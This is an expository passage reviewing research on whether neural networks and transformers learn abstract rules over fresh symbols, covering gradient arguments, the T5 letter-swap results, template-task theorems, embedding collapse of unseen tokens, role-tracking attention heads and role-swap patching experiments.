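Much of the network's failure follows from how it received the syllables. With *one-hot* inputs, every token has its own entry in the input vector, which is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise. In a vocabulary of la, di, ba and tu, "la" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "ba" is (0, 0, 1, 0). Unit i in the first layer computes

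hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

and gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight by

ΔWᵢⱼ = −η (∂L/∂hᵢ) xⱼ

where L is the loss and η the learning rate. If "ba" never occurs in training, x₃ is always 0, and so is the change to every weight Wᵢ₃. These weights keep their random starting values, which then determine how the network responds to "ba" in the test. Geiger and colleagues use this argument to explain the early failures.

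Predicting a fresh token is harder still. Let the score of token k be uₖ · h, where h is the last hidden vector and uₖ the token's output weights, and let pₖ be the probability that the softmax computes from it. One training example changes the output weights by

Δuₖ = −η (pₖ − yₖ) h

where yₖ is 1 if k is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, the change is −ηpₖh, which lowers its score on that example by ηpₖ‖h‖². Every example pushes the token's own score down, and none pushes it up.

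Weyde and Kopparti tested four types of network with one-hot inputs on twelve letters, using six for training and the other six for validation and testing. The networks learned the training sequences perfectly. With the new letters, they distinguished ABA from ABB at the chance level of 50 percent, and none exceeded 55 percent on any of the classification tasks. When the recurrent networks had to predict the third letter, their accuracy was zero, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing. They mostly predicted letters from the training set, as one would expect if training had lowered the predicted probabilities of all the others.

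Untrained weights explain only part of the failure, however. In a control experiment, Weyde and Kopparti used all twelve letters in training and held back only particular sequences. Accuracy was still 50 percent, and they infer that a network also needs a predefined way to compare tokens. But twelve letters allow only 132 sequences of the form ABA, and they trained on only half of the data. Twelve separate rules such as "d first and d last" would have classified most of the test sequences correctly without any general notion of sameness. Since the networks didn't learn even those rules, the small training set was probably part of the problem.

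Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, replied to Marcus in the same year. One proposal was to use *distributed* inputs, in which tokens share entries. If the entries stand for phonetic features, "ba" uses weights already trained on "da" and "pa". However, the network can handle a new token only if it combines familiar features. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this limit with coloured shapes. If no circle occurs in training, the entry for "circle" is always zero and its weights stay untrained.

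Other connectionists first trained the network to recognise repeated items, then taught it ABA and ABB. Because the network learns sameness from a separate task, its success is weaker evidence that the sequences alone are enough to learn the patterns, although infants have also heard many repeated sounds by seven months. According to Weyde and Kopparti, the only specific results for this approach were 100 percent accuracy on four test items, and another group could not reproduce them.

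### Learning equality from random vectors

Geiger and colleagues instead gave each object a random vector in which practically every entry is non-zero. A fresh object then has new numbers in familiar entries, so it uses trained weights. A network can compute sameness from such vectors by subtraction. Let a and b be the vectors of two objects, and let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

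ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) + ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ) = |aᵢ − bᵢ|

and the sum over all entries is zero only if the objects are the same. This works for any objects, just as subtracting pitches gives the interval in any key. The same weights would also solve the task for one-hot inputs, but training can't find them for entries that are always zero.

With vectors of ten entries, a network with one hidden layer needed more than 1,000 training pairs to become nearly perfect on pairs of new vectors. For ABA, Geiger and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its hidden state, on correct sequences only. To let it predict new objects, they had it output a vector instead of softmax probabilities and took the object with the nearest vector as its prediction. Given a new object x, it had to produce any other object and then x again. It learned to do this only after tens of thousands of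 training examples, counting repetitions of the same 380 sequences.

A harder task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to learn this. Geiger and colleagues then applied an already trained equality network three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. This arrangement scored above chance without further training and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. However, the researchers chose the arrangement by hand, so the network didn't have to discover the structure of the task.

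These results refute the claim that standard networks can't learn equality, but similarity may explain some of the success. The ABA results in the main text are for vectors with two entries, so the 20 training objects are scattered over a plane, and a new object will often lie close to one of them. The network could then generalise from neighbouring objects, as animals do in Spence's theory. This explanation is less plausible for the equality task with ten-entry vectors, because a thousand pairs cover very little of a twenty-dimensional space. But the new vectors came from the same distribution as the training vectors. Testing vectors outside that range would show whether the network had learned a general subtraction.

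### Swapping the vocabularies of two classes

Modern language models have already learned vectors for most symbols that a tester might choose. In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) fine-tuned (trained further) T5, a transformer that turns input text into output text. In one task, it had to copy or reverse a series of letters, depending on a word at the start of the input. In three classification tasks, it had to decide whether one half of the series copied or reversed the other, whether the whole series was a palindrome, and whether any letter occurred twice.

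They fine-tuned the model with ten letters and tested it with ten others. In a second experiment, each class had its own ten letters during fine-tuning. All palindromes might use one set, for example, and all other sequences the second. They then swapped the sets for testing. In some versions, 1 or 10 percent of the fine-tuning examples used the other class's letters. The table gives the accuracy for each task's two classes.

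| Task | New letters | Swapped letters | Swapped, 1% mixed | Swapped, 10% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy / reverse | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Detect copy / reversal | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Palindrome / none | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Repetition / none | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.10 |

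The accuracies near zero mean that T5 classified the sequences by their letters, not their structure. Without mixing, both rules fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, so the swapped test shows which rule T5 learned when either would work. It doesn't show that T5 was unable to learn the structural rule, and the high scores with new letters suggest that it could. T5's bias toward letters was strong. Even with 10 percent mixing, when the letter rule was wrong for a tenth of the training examples, T5 still used letters to detect repetitions.

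Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues attribute T5's better results on copying and reversing to its ability to use the input and output as an external memory, attending to one position at a time. A simpler explanation is that the correct cue in that task was the word "copy" or "reverse", which T5 only had to read, whereas the classification tasks required it to compare letters. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues also caution that success with new letters need not come from an abstract rule, because T5 may have treated the new letters like the old ones due to their similar embeddings.

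### When a transformer generalises to fresh symbols

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of problems and proves results about them. A *template* is a string, such as αβα, that contains placeholders called *wildcards*. Replacing each wildcard with a different token that is not already in the template produces an example. The template ααβST can therefore produce QQRST, but not QQQST or QQSST. Each template has a numerical label, and a model that has learned the task must give the right label for any choice of tokens, including tokens absent from its training data.

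The simplest such task gives αα the label +1 and αβ the label −1. Suppose a very wide, fully connected network trains on AA, BB and AB with one-hot inputs. In the theory, its prediction for a new string depends on a *kernel* K, which measures how similar that string is to each training string. For this network, K depends only on how many positions hold the same token in both strings. Neither CC nor CD matches any training string in any position, so the network must give them the same score, however much data it has seen. This argument relies on one-hot inputs, so it doesn't conflict with Geiger and colleagues' success with random vectors.

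A transformer can also compare the tokens within a string. Let the rows of a matrix X be the one-hot vectors of the string's tokens. Then XXᵀ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token and a 0 elsewhere. For both ABA and CDC, its rows are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The transformer's kernel depends on this relational code, so it can distinguish CC from CD.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that this is enough for an infinitely wide transformer with one layer, in which training changes only the final weights and leaves the others at their random starting values. Their theorem assumes a finite set of templates that all end in the same special token, with no string fitting two of them. It also assumes a squared-error loss with a suitable penalty on large weights, and a cosine as the network's activation function. Almost any choice of the remaining constants will do. With n training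 examples, the prediction f̂(x) for any string x that fits template z then satisfies

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). Here f*(z) is the correct label, and C and c are positive constants that don't depend on n or ρ. The *diversity* ρ is 1/q, where q is the highest probability with which any one token appears among the substitutes in any template. With two wildcards and m equally likely tokens, ρ is m/2. More examples reduce only the first term of the bound, and halving the second takes four times the diversity.

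The proof led Boix-Adserà and colleagues to make a small change to the architecture. An attention head normally compares two embeddings using the matrix W_K W_Qᵀ, which they replace with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, where a is a trainable number. This adds the embeddings' dot product, scaled by a, to the attention score, which helps the head detect equal tokens. On several template tasks, the change reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten. They also found heads in the pretrained GPT-2 whose matrices already had a strong diagonal. Large language models have learned their own attention circuits for the patterns ABA and ABB. The added term makes sameness easier to use, but it doesn't guarantee that the model treats all symbols alike, whereas some other architectures do.

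### Accidental overlaps between training examples

Diversity doesn't fully describe how training examples share tokens. Suppose a template has two wildcards and there are six letters. In one dataset all pairs of letters are equally likely, and in another only AB, CD and EF occur, equally often. Each letter appears in a third of the examples in both datasets, so the diversity ρ is 3 for both. But two random examples share at least one letter with probability 0.6 in the first dataset and 0.33 in the second.

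Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, record these overlaps in a *collision graph*. Each example is a node, coloured according to its template. An edge joins two examples if they share a substituted token, or if a substituted token in one is a fixed token in the other's template. Their theory covers classification with a fixed set of labels and a logistic loss, and its main result for two labels rests on five assumptions:

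- No string fits two of the r templates.
- Every template a has a probability pₐ > 0.
- Renaming tokens leaves the kernel unchanged: K(x, x′) = K(π(x), π(x′)) for every permutation π of the vocabulary.
- The matrix N of kernel values between templates, computed from pairs of strings without overlaps, is symmetric and positive definite.
- K(x, x) is bounded.

Let λ be the strength of the penalty on large weights, f̂(x) the trained classifier's score, and S(x) the score of an ideal classifier that works with templates and N alone, so that overlaps can't affect it. For a fresh string x and any δ between 0 and 1,

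P(|f̂(x) − S(x)| ≤ B(x, δ)) ≥ 1 − r exp(−n p_min/8) − δ

where n is the number of independent training examples, p_min is the smallest template probability, and B is the smallest of five bounds calculated from the collision graph. Suppose x has the label y, either +1 or −1. If the ideal margin yS(x) is greater than ε + s and B is at most s, then yf̂(x) is greater than ε with at least the same probability, so the classifier is right.

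With two equally common templates and 200 examples, the exponential term is below 0.00001, so the size of B matters much more. Guan and Bradic also show that a small enough λ raises the ideal margin above any chosen value. But a smaller λ makes the trained classifier more sensitive to overlaps, whose effect grows as 1/λ and 1/λ² in the simplest of their stability bounds. Reducing the penalty is therefore not enough to satisfy the conditions.

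The third assumption ensures from the start that renaming tokens doesn't change the kernel. Random initial weights can give the infinitely wide model this property because they aren't biased towards any token. The theory then explains how a limited training set can disturb that symmetry. Guan and Bradic acknowledge that the theory, like the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, doesn't cover a transformer whose embeddings and attention weights change during training.

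### Producing a fresh symbol

To classify CDC, the model only has to output a label that was correct for many training examples, but to continue C D with another C, it has to output C even though training has only lowered C's score. Boix-Adserà and colleagues study an even simpler task, in which a model with one attention layer reads a single token and has to repeat it. The model uses the same vectors for input and output, as many language models do. If M is a head's combined value and output matrix, W_V W_Oᵀ, and e_D is the vector for D, the head adds e_DᵀMe_D to the score for repeating D.

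Early training on A, B and C adds roughly a multiple of e_A e_Aᵀ + e_B e_Bᵀ + e_C e_Cᵀ to M. This raises the score for repeating D in proportion to

(e_A·e_D)² + (e_B·e_D)² + (e_C·e_D)²

For random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, each term averages 1/d. With 1,000 dimensions, the sum is about 0.003, compared with about 1 for repeating A. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the initial improvement on a fresh token vanishes as the dimension grows. The proof covers only the start of training, but copying also failed in their experiments as the dimension increased.

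They remedy this by replacing M with M + bI, where b is another trainable number. This adds b‖e_D‖² to the score for D, and training on A, B and C increases b because a larger b raises their scores too. The terms with a and b together add only 288 parameters to GPT-2. They lowered its perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 after training on the smaller of two collections of Wikipedia text, and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger one. In Guan and Bradic's experiments, the a term helped most with classification, while the b term helped most when the answer was itself a symbol.

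### When fresh symbols become indistinguishable

A model that can copy one new symbol may still fail when a problem contains several. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?", with the reasoning written out before the answer. They kept 100 tokens out of training and used them in the test, either for the queried symbol alone or for every symbol.

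The standard transformer failed both tests. Lazić and colleagues then added *copy attention*, a set of heads that pass input embeddings directly to the output. These heads do much the same job as bI. With them and 9,600 training symbols, the model could handle one fresh symbol. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols could do so early in training but later lost the ability. When all the symbols were fresh, copy attention didn't help, whatever the number of training symbols.

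The reason seems to be that the output vectors of unseen tokens become nearly identical. For gradient descent with learning rate η and *weight decay* λ, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, Lazić and colleagues prove that the vectors Wᵢ and Wⱼ of two tokens that are never correct satisfy

‖Wⱼ′ − Wᵢ′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) ‖Wⱼ − Wᵢ‖

The primes mark the vectors after one step, r is the maximum length of the final hidden vector, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. Weight decay multiplies the distance by 1 − λη. The downward pushes on the two tokens mostly cancel, and the remainder is at most ηr²p times the distance. The vectors therefore approach each other whenever r²p is less than λ. This condition holds once the model has learned that neither token occurs, provided that layer normalisation or something similar limits r.

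In experiments with the AdamW optimiser, which the proof doesn't cover, the vectors of unseen tokens came to point in similar directions even without weight decay. The downward pushes can explain this too, since they move unseen tokens with similar probabilities by nearly the same amount. For example, moving (1, 0) and (0, 1) by (−3, −3) gives (−2, −3) and (−3, −2), which are the same distance apart as before, but the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.92. Because these models also use the output vectors as input embeddings, they can hardly distinguish the fresh symbols when reading a problem.

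Preventing this collapse restored much of the ability. When Lazić and colleagues froze all the embeddings at their random starting values, every model generalised to new symbols, even without copy attention. This is consistent with the theorem about copying, because the theorem lets the dimension grow while the number of training tokens stays fixed. With 9,600 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the sum of squares in the copying example would be about 9 instead of 0.003, so training on many symbols can have much the same effect as adding bI. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked when there were enough training symbols or the model had copy attention.

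Some results fit the explanation less well. Freezing or resetting only the symbols' embeddings worked less well than treating all embeddings alike, and Lazić and colleagues don't know why. When they stopped the resets after 10,000 steps, the vectors for unseen symbols collapsed again, to an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet models with copy attention and at least 600 training symbols still generalised. The collapse makes unseen symbols harder to tell apart, but a model with sharp enough attention can apparently use the small differences that remain.

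The same pattern appears in Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest version, with about 1 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' embeddings is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the larger versions, the average is 0.23 to 0.33 for reserved tokens and at most 0.03 for ordinary ones.

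Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version on logic problems. It reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with the reserved tokens. The collapse may explain the difference, although letters also have the advantage of appearing often as variable names in the model's training data. Giving the reserved tokens new random vectors before fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

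## Attention circuits that track roles instead of tokens

A model that has detected the ABA pattern in "x y x, p q" should continue with p. If the tokens are arbitrary, it can't predict p from what usually follows q, so it has to use each token's *role*, meaning its place in the pattern, such as A or B. Correct answers with new tokens don't show how a model represents roles, so researchers have traced the computation through individual attention heads, the units within a transformer layer that each compute their own attention weights.

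*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies attention circuits that track roles in Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, built from random English tokens, and an unfinished third. The model completed the third example correctly in 95 percent of prompts. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head, in early, middle and late layers, perform most of the computation.

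### From tokens to roles and back

The shorter prompt "x y x, p q" shows the steps. *Symbol abstraction heads* act first, at the third token. The third token's query matches the first token's key because both tokens are x. The values in these heads mainly carry a token's place within the example, rather than the token itself as in many other heads. The third position therefore receives a signal like "same as the first place", which amounts to role A. In "x y y", it would receive "same as the second place", or role B.

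*Symbolic induction heads* act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to predict the next token. They attend to the last item of each complete example and fetch its role. The model has now predicted the role A but not yet the token p. *Retrieval heads* then use the predicted role as a query. They attend to p, which has the matching role in the unfinished example, and pass on the token itself as the value.

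The second step resembles an ordinary *induction head*, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Such a head can't complete this prompt, because q hasn't occurred before. Yang and colleagues scored every head on both ordinary and symbolic induction and found almost no correlation between the scores (r = 0.13). Symbolic induction scores correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with a measure of how much a head contributes to *function vectors*, internal summaries of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

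### Evidence from patching

The main evidence comes from copying activations between prompts, a causal intervention known as patching. One pair of prompts was equivalent to these:

- x y x, p q (rule ABA, answer p)
- y x x, q p (rule ABB, answer p)

Both examples end in x, but x has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. If a head represents the role, copying its output at that x from the second prompt into the first should change the model's answer to the first prompt from p to q. The correct answer is p in both prompts, so copying the output of a head that only carried the answer could not produce q.

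To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used "x y x, p q" and "x y x, q p". These have the same rule but different answers, so a head that carries the token itself should also change the first answer to q. In both tests, the effect of a patch is

s = (f\*[q] − f\*[p]) − (f[q] − f[p])

where f[q] is the model's score for q before the patch and f\*[q] the score afterwards.

The role patch worked in early layers at the last item of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The token patch worked in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Relatively few heads were responsible for each effect, and their attention patterns agreed with the proposed steps. For instance, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA examples, and from the third to the second in ABB examples. This pattern was sharper in the second example in the prompt than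 in the first.

Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Switching off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers reduced it to zero only when almost no heads were left. The model needs the high-scoring heads for this task, but they may not be specific to roles. Heads that produce function vectors contribute to many tasks, so switching them off would probably harm those tasks too. Testing the model on an unrelated task with the same heads switched off would show how specific the effect is.

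The role code also carries some information about the token. Outputs of the first two kinds of head were most alike when the role was the same, but they were also somewhat more alike when the token was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is identical.

### Swapping roles in models trained from scratch

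Researchers can't tell from a pretrained model which features of its training produced such a circuit. For *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained transformers with the GPT-2 small architecture (12 layers with 12 heads each) on this task alone. The model predicts the sixth token from the first five, such as x y x p q. They found three heads in the first layer that behave like symbol abstraction heads.

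They didn't find the other two kinds. Instead, the model stores p and q at the final position in separate subspaces, one for each role, and then applies a rotation that depends on the rule. In a simplified version, the first coordinate holds the A token, the second holds the B token, and the output layer reads only the second. ABB needs no rotation because q is already in the second coordinate, while ABA needs a quarter turn to move p there.

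Probes trained on one rule and tested on the other support this account. A probe trained on ABA prompts to detect that p is the correct answer could detect either "p is correct" or "p has role A", which are equivalent under ABA but opposite under ABB. The probes always followed the role in the first five layers and always followed the answer from the eighth layer on.

To measure how far a model relies on a role code, Li and Webb swap the roles directly. They average the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts with the same tokens to get e_B. In a new ABA prompt, they change the activation z at the third token in every layer:

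z ← z − e_A + e_B

A prompt counts as a flip if the swap changes the answer from p to q, the answer under the opposite rule. The *flip rate* is the share of test prompts that flip.

Averaging cancels whatever is specific to particular tokens. If a model stored the rule differently for each combination of tokens, the difference between e_B and e_A would contain little that helps with a new prompt. A high flip rate is therefore good evidence that the model has a relational code and uses it. A low flip rate is weaker evidence against a relational code, because a model could, for example, compare the first and third tokens only at the final position, and then changing the role at the third token might have no effect.

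### How many combinations the training data contain

Li and Webb varied the vocabulary size, using 2 million training prompts each time, and measured the flip rate when accuracy on new prompts first reached 95 percent. The middle columns of the table, calculated from their setup, show how many examples of the form x y x or x y y are possible and how often each would occur in training on average.

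| Tokens | Possible examples | Training prompts per example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | near 100% |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 0.01 | near 100% |

With 50 tokens, a model sees every possible example hundreds of times, so it can memorize which rule each one follows and still do well on new prompts, which combine a known example with a different query. With 10,000 tokens, most test examples are new. The early solution in small vocabularies seems more likely to be a memorized table of token combinations than the "first-order statistics" (frequencies of individual tokens) that Li and Webb propose. In this experiment, every token is equally likely in every position under both rules, so individual tokens carry no information about the rule.

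With 100 tokens, the flip rate also rose from 5 percent with two rules to 95 percent with ten. But the ten rules use longer patterns, and some, such as ABCBA, contain three different tokens. This raises the number of possible examples from 19,800 to about 3 million, so the variety of examples may explain the improvement just as well as the variety of rules.

Li and Webb also varied the number of training prompts with the vocabulary fixed at 10,000. The flip rate was near zero with 200 prompts and reached 100 percent with 100,000. This result is less informative because the models trained on the least data failed completely on new prompts.

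### When tokens are tied to roles

In another experiment, some tokens occurred only in role A during training and others only in role B. When every token is restricted this way, the model can infer the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. As the share of restricted tokens rose from 0 to 100 percent, the flip rate fell from 98 percent to near zero. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum throughout, so it could not show which models had a role code.

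With a vocabulary of 100 and every token tied to a role, the models failed on prompts that reversed the tokens' roles. With larger vocabularies they succeeded, even though the shortcut was still available. This may be because the shortcut requires learning each token's role separately, while a method of comparing tokens works for all of them. In the previous section, T5 classified sequences by their letters instead of their structure, but it had only ten letters to learn for each class.

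The flip rates in this experiment are hard to interpret. Li and Webb measured them on the reversed prompts, and a prompt can count as a non-flip simply because the model can't handle reversed roles, so the low flip rate and the low reversed accuracy may partly reflect the same failure. With no tokens tied to roles, the flip rate was 98 percent here but 5 percent in the vocabulary experiment, and this difference is unexplained. The task should be the same in both, since the training curves here are for a vocabulary of 100. The later experiment used 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million, and the flip rates may also have been measured at different times.

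When Li and Webb kept training the models with small vocabularies (50 or 100 tokens), the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95 percent accuracy. They compare the delay to *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later finds a general solution. They trained without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the late rise.

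A much smaller model, with two layers and about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96 percent as soon as its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution, but a table of 4,900 examples might well fit in half a million parameters. The small model also took longer to solve the task, which may have given the role code time to develop before accuracy reached the threshold. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that two layers were enough for a model to learn abstract templates and use them to complete patterns.

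### Is attention necessary?

Attention seems well suited to this task because it compares tokens directly. Li and Webb tested which of its features matter by changing them one at a time, with a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate was 100 percent when they gave each position its own weights in the small networks between attention layers, and also when they used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. It was about 90 percent, and varied more between runs, when they replaced the query-key product with a small learned network.

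A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a network of fully connected layers without attention, reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs. Its input was the embeddings of all positions joined into one vector. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its maximum accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Tying tokens to roles lowered its flip rate in much the same way.

Li and Webb draw all their tokens from the training vocabulary, so the MLP has already learned an embedding for each and can compare two embeddings by subtraction, as Geiger and colleagues' networks could with random vectors. The result doesn't show that an MLP would handle symbols it hadn't seen in training. It is therefore consistent with the argument of Boix-Adserà and colleagues that a wide, fully connected network can't tell CC from CD if it has never seen C or D.

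The swap is also less precise in the MLP than in the transformer. It changes the whole hidden vector instead of only the third position, because the MLP has no separate stream for each position. The swap shows that the MLP's hidden states contain a signal for the rule that works for many tokens, but Li and Webb leave open where and how the network computes it.

They conclude that symbolic mechanisms arise mainly from data diversity, not architecture. They have good evidence that attention isn't necessary, at least for this task. But they tested the modified transformers only with the largest vocabulary, where the role code develops easily, and architecture might matter more when the data are less varied.

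Diversity alone may not be enough for harder tasks either. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. It reports better results from *meta-learning*, in which a network practises learning new tasks from a few examples. Li and Webb's setup partly resembles meta-learning, since the model must work out the rule again for every prompt.

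None of the swaps test whether the role signal survives when the pattern moves to a different position. The prompts always start at the first position, and both networks use absolute position embeddings, so the signal could mean "same as position 1" rather than "same as the first item of this example". A flip rate of 100 percent shows that the code doesn't depend on particular tokens, but it may still depend on particular positions. Putting different numbers of unrelated tokens before the prompt would test this.

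### Binding an attribute to its owner

Li and Webb repeated the study with a task about pairs, in which the correct answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2024 that language models solve such problems with *binding identifiers*. In their account, the model adds one abstract label to both "Alice" and "friendly" and another to both "Bob" and "tall". To answer, it looks up the label of the queried name and retrieves the attribute with the same label.

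Li and Webb estimated the two labels by averaging activations at the final token, as they did for roles. Replacing the second label with the first should change the answer to "friendly", and it did on 100 percent of prompts in both the transformer and the MLP. The success rate fell to 23 percent with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and to 44 percent when each token could be only a name or only an attribute during training.

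The second decline is harder to explain than the one for ABA and ABB. Knowing which tokens are names doesn't reveal which attribute belongs to whom, so a model can't solve the task just by tying tokens to roles. If Li and Webb again tested with reversed roles, the model had to answer with tokens that had never been correct answers in training. As in the work on fresh symbols, training may simply have lowered those tokens' scores.

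The labels might also be absolute positions. There are always two pairs, in the same four positions, so "first label" can't be distinguished from "the attribute is at position 2". Li and Webb's patching experiments show that two first-layer heads carry the label independently of the token, but the experiments don't distinguish an abstract label from a position either. Varying the distance between the pairs would help to tell these two explanations apart.

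### Variables that change meaning in every sequence

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with richer relations than sameness. Each sequence lists products from the multiplication tables of one or more groups, whose members here are abstract elements instead of transformations. One such group is addition on a clock with three hours. If r stands for 0, p for 1 and q for 2, then pp = q, pr = p and pq = r. In the next sequence, the same letters may stand for different elements or belong to a different group, so the model can't store a letter's meaning in its embedding.

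A four-layer transformer learned to predict the products almost perfectly, even when neither the queried product nor its reverse (qp for pq) had appeared earlier in the sequence. It also succeeded on eight-element groups that were absent from its training data. Its accuracy collapsed on tables filled in arbitrarily, as one would expect, because the known entries of such a table don't determine the missing ones.

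Todd and colleagues identified three methods beyond copying an earlier answer word for word:

- *Commutative copying* uses qp = r to answer pq. One head does most of the copying, of both exact and reversed facts. It also copies wrong answers, both from false facts inserted into the sequence and in groups where the order of multiplication matters.
- *Identity recognition* uses the element that leaves others unchanged, r in the example. For the query rp, one head raises the scores of both r and p, and another lowers the score of r because earlier facts have shown it to be the identity.
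- *Cancellation* works by elimination. Every element occurs exactly once in each row of the table, so after pp = q and pr = p, the only answer left for pq is r.

Todd and colleagues tested copying directly by patching the output of the copying head into a sequence where copying was impossible. The probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. For cancellation, they looked for one subspace that holds the set of possible answers and another that holds the eliminated ones. Replacing the first with its counterpart from another sequence gave the predicted answer 99.8 percent of the time. But they had trained the subspace to produce that result, so this success is less surprising than the success of Li and Webb's role vectors, which are plain averages.

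The model did less well when it had to chain several facts together, getting about 60 percent correct. During training, it first learned which tokens belong to the same group, then how to copy, then identity recognition and cancellation at about the same time, and finally how to chain facts.

This happened with only 16 variable tokens, whereas Li and Webb's models initially developed no measurable role code with 50. But 16 tokens can stand for the elements of a ten-element group in about 29 billion ways, far too many to store. This suggests that the number of different assignments matters more than the size of the vocabulary, although the comparison isn't exact because the tasks and measurements differ.

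### Why training can preserve a relational solution

Musat and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why training on relabelable data can lead to weights that treat tokens alike. Consider a matrix W whose entry Wᵢⱼ determines how strongly a query from token i matches a key from token j. Relabeling the tokens changes W to UWUᵀ, where U is the matrix of the permutation. If relabeled sequences are as likely as the originals, and the rest of the model treats all tokens alike, the average loss doesn't change:

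L(UWUᵀ) = L(W)

Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient is equivariant:

∇L(UWUᵀ) = U ∇L(W) Uᵀ

Suppose W is unchanged by every relabeling, so UWUᵀ = W. The equation then becomes ∇L(W) = U∇L(W)Uᵀ, so the gradient is also unchanged by every relabeling. Subtracting a multiple of the gradient from W preserves this property, as does every later step.

Very few matrices have this property. If all permutations are admissible, all diagonal entries of W must be equal, and so must all off-diagonal entries. With 16 tokens, W then has two free parameters instead of 256. Centring the embeddings so that they average to zero removes the second, leaving only aI, the multiple of the identity that Boix-Adserà and colleagues added to attention by hand. If the tokens also form fixed pairs, such as salt and pepper, W can also include a multiple of C, the matrix that maps each token to its partner.

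The full theorem extends this argument to several layers and to positions. In the tasks it covers, a model reads short blocks of tokens separated by random distances, so only positions within a block are informative. A head can match a token with itself or its partner, or a position with itself or one a fixed number of places back. Later layers can do the same with information that earlier heads fetched. The weights built from these operations form the *invariant manifold*, a low-dimensional set that training never leaves once it enters.

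For a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, the manifold has 28 dimensions. Musat and colleagues trained such a model to answer b after a b … a, and only four of the 28 coordinates grew appreciably. Three of them form an ordinary induction head. The first layer attends to the previous token, so the position of b receives a copy of a. The second layer uses the final a to find this copy, and the output layer reads out b. The fourth coordinate multiplies C and gives a token's usual partner, whatever the context.

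Keeping only the first three coordinates preserved the model's accuracy on answers that depend on the context (0.75, compared with 0.77 for the full model). Removing any one of the three reduced this accuracy to 0.05 or less. With only the fourth coordinate, accuracy was 0.99 on memorised pairs and 0.01 on answers that depend on the context. The manifold therefore contains memorised associations as well as the induction head, and staying on it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from context.

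The solution a model learns depends on its training data. Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, only the cases it can't predict from memory still train the induction head, so the head's gradient shrinks to roughly that share of its former size. In the earlier example with "Alan" and "Turing", memory gave the right answer in 81 percent of cases, which would leave the induction head with about 19 percent of its former gradient. Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence increases the gradient roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions. In a three-layer model, any two layers can form the induction head, and the starting weights determine which two do.

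Musat and colleagues prove that the manifold is invariant, meaning that weights that start on it stay on it, provided that training follows the average gradient over all possible data. The proof also assumes perpendicular embeddings and fixed value matrices, and it treats the product of the query and key matrices as a single matrix. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which are almost never on the manifold, and uses a limited sample of data, which disturbs the symmetry. In experiments, Musat and colleagues found that the weights moved closer to the manifold during training, but they don't prove that it attracts weights from outside.

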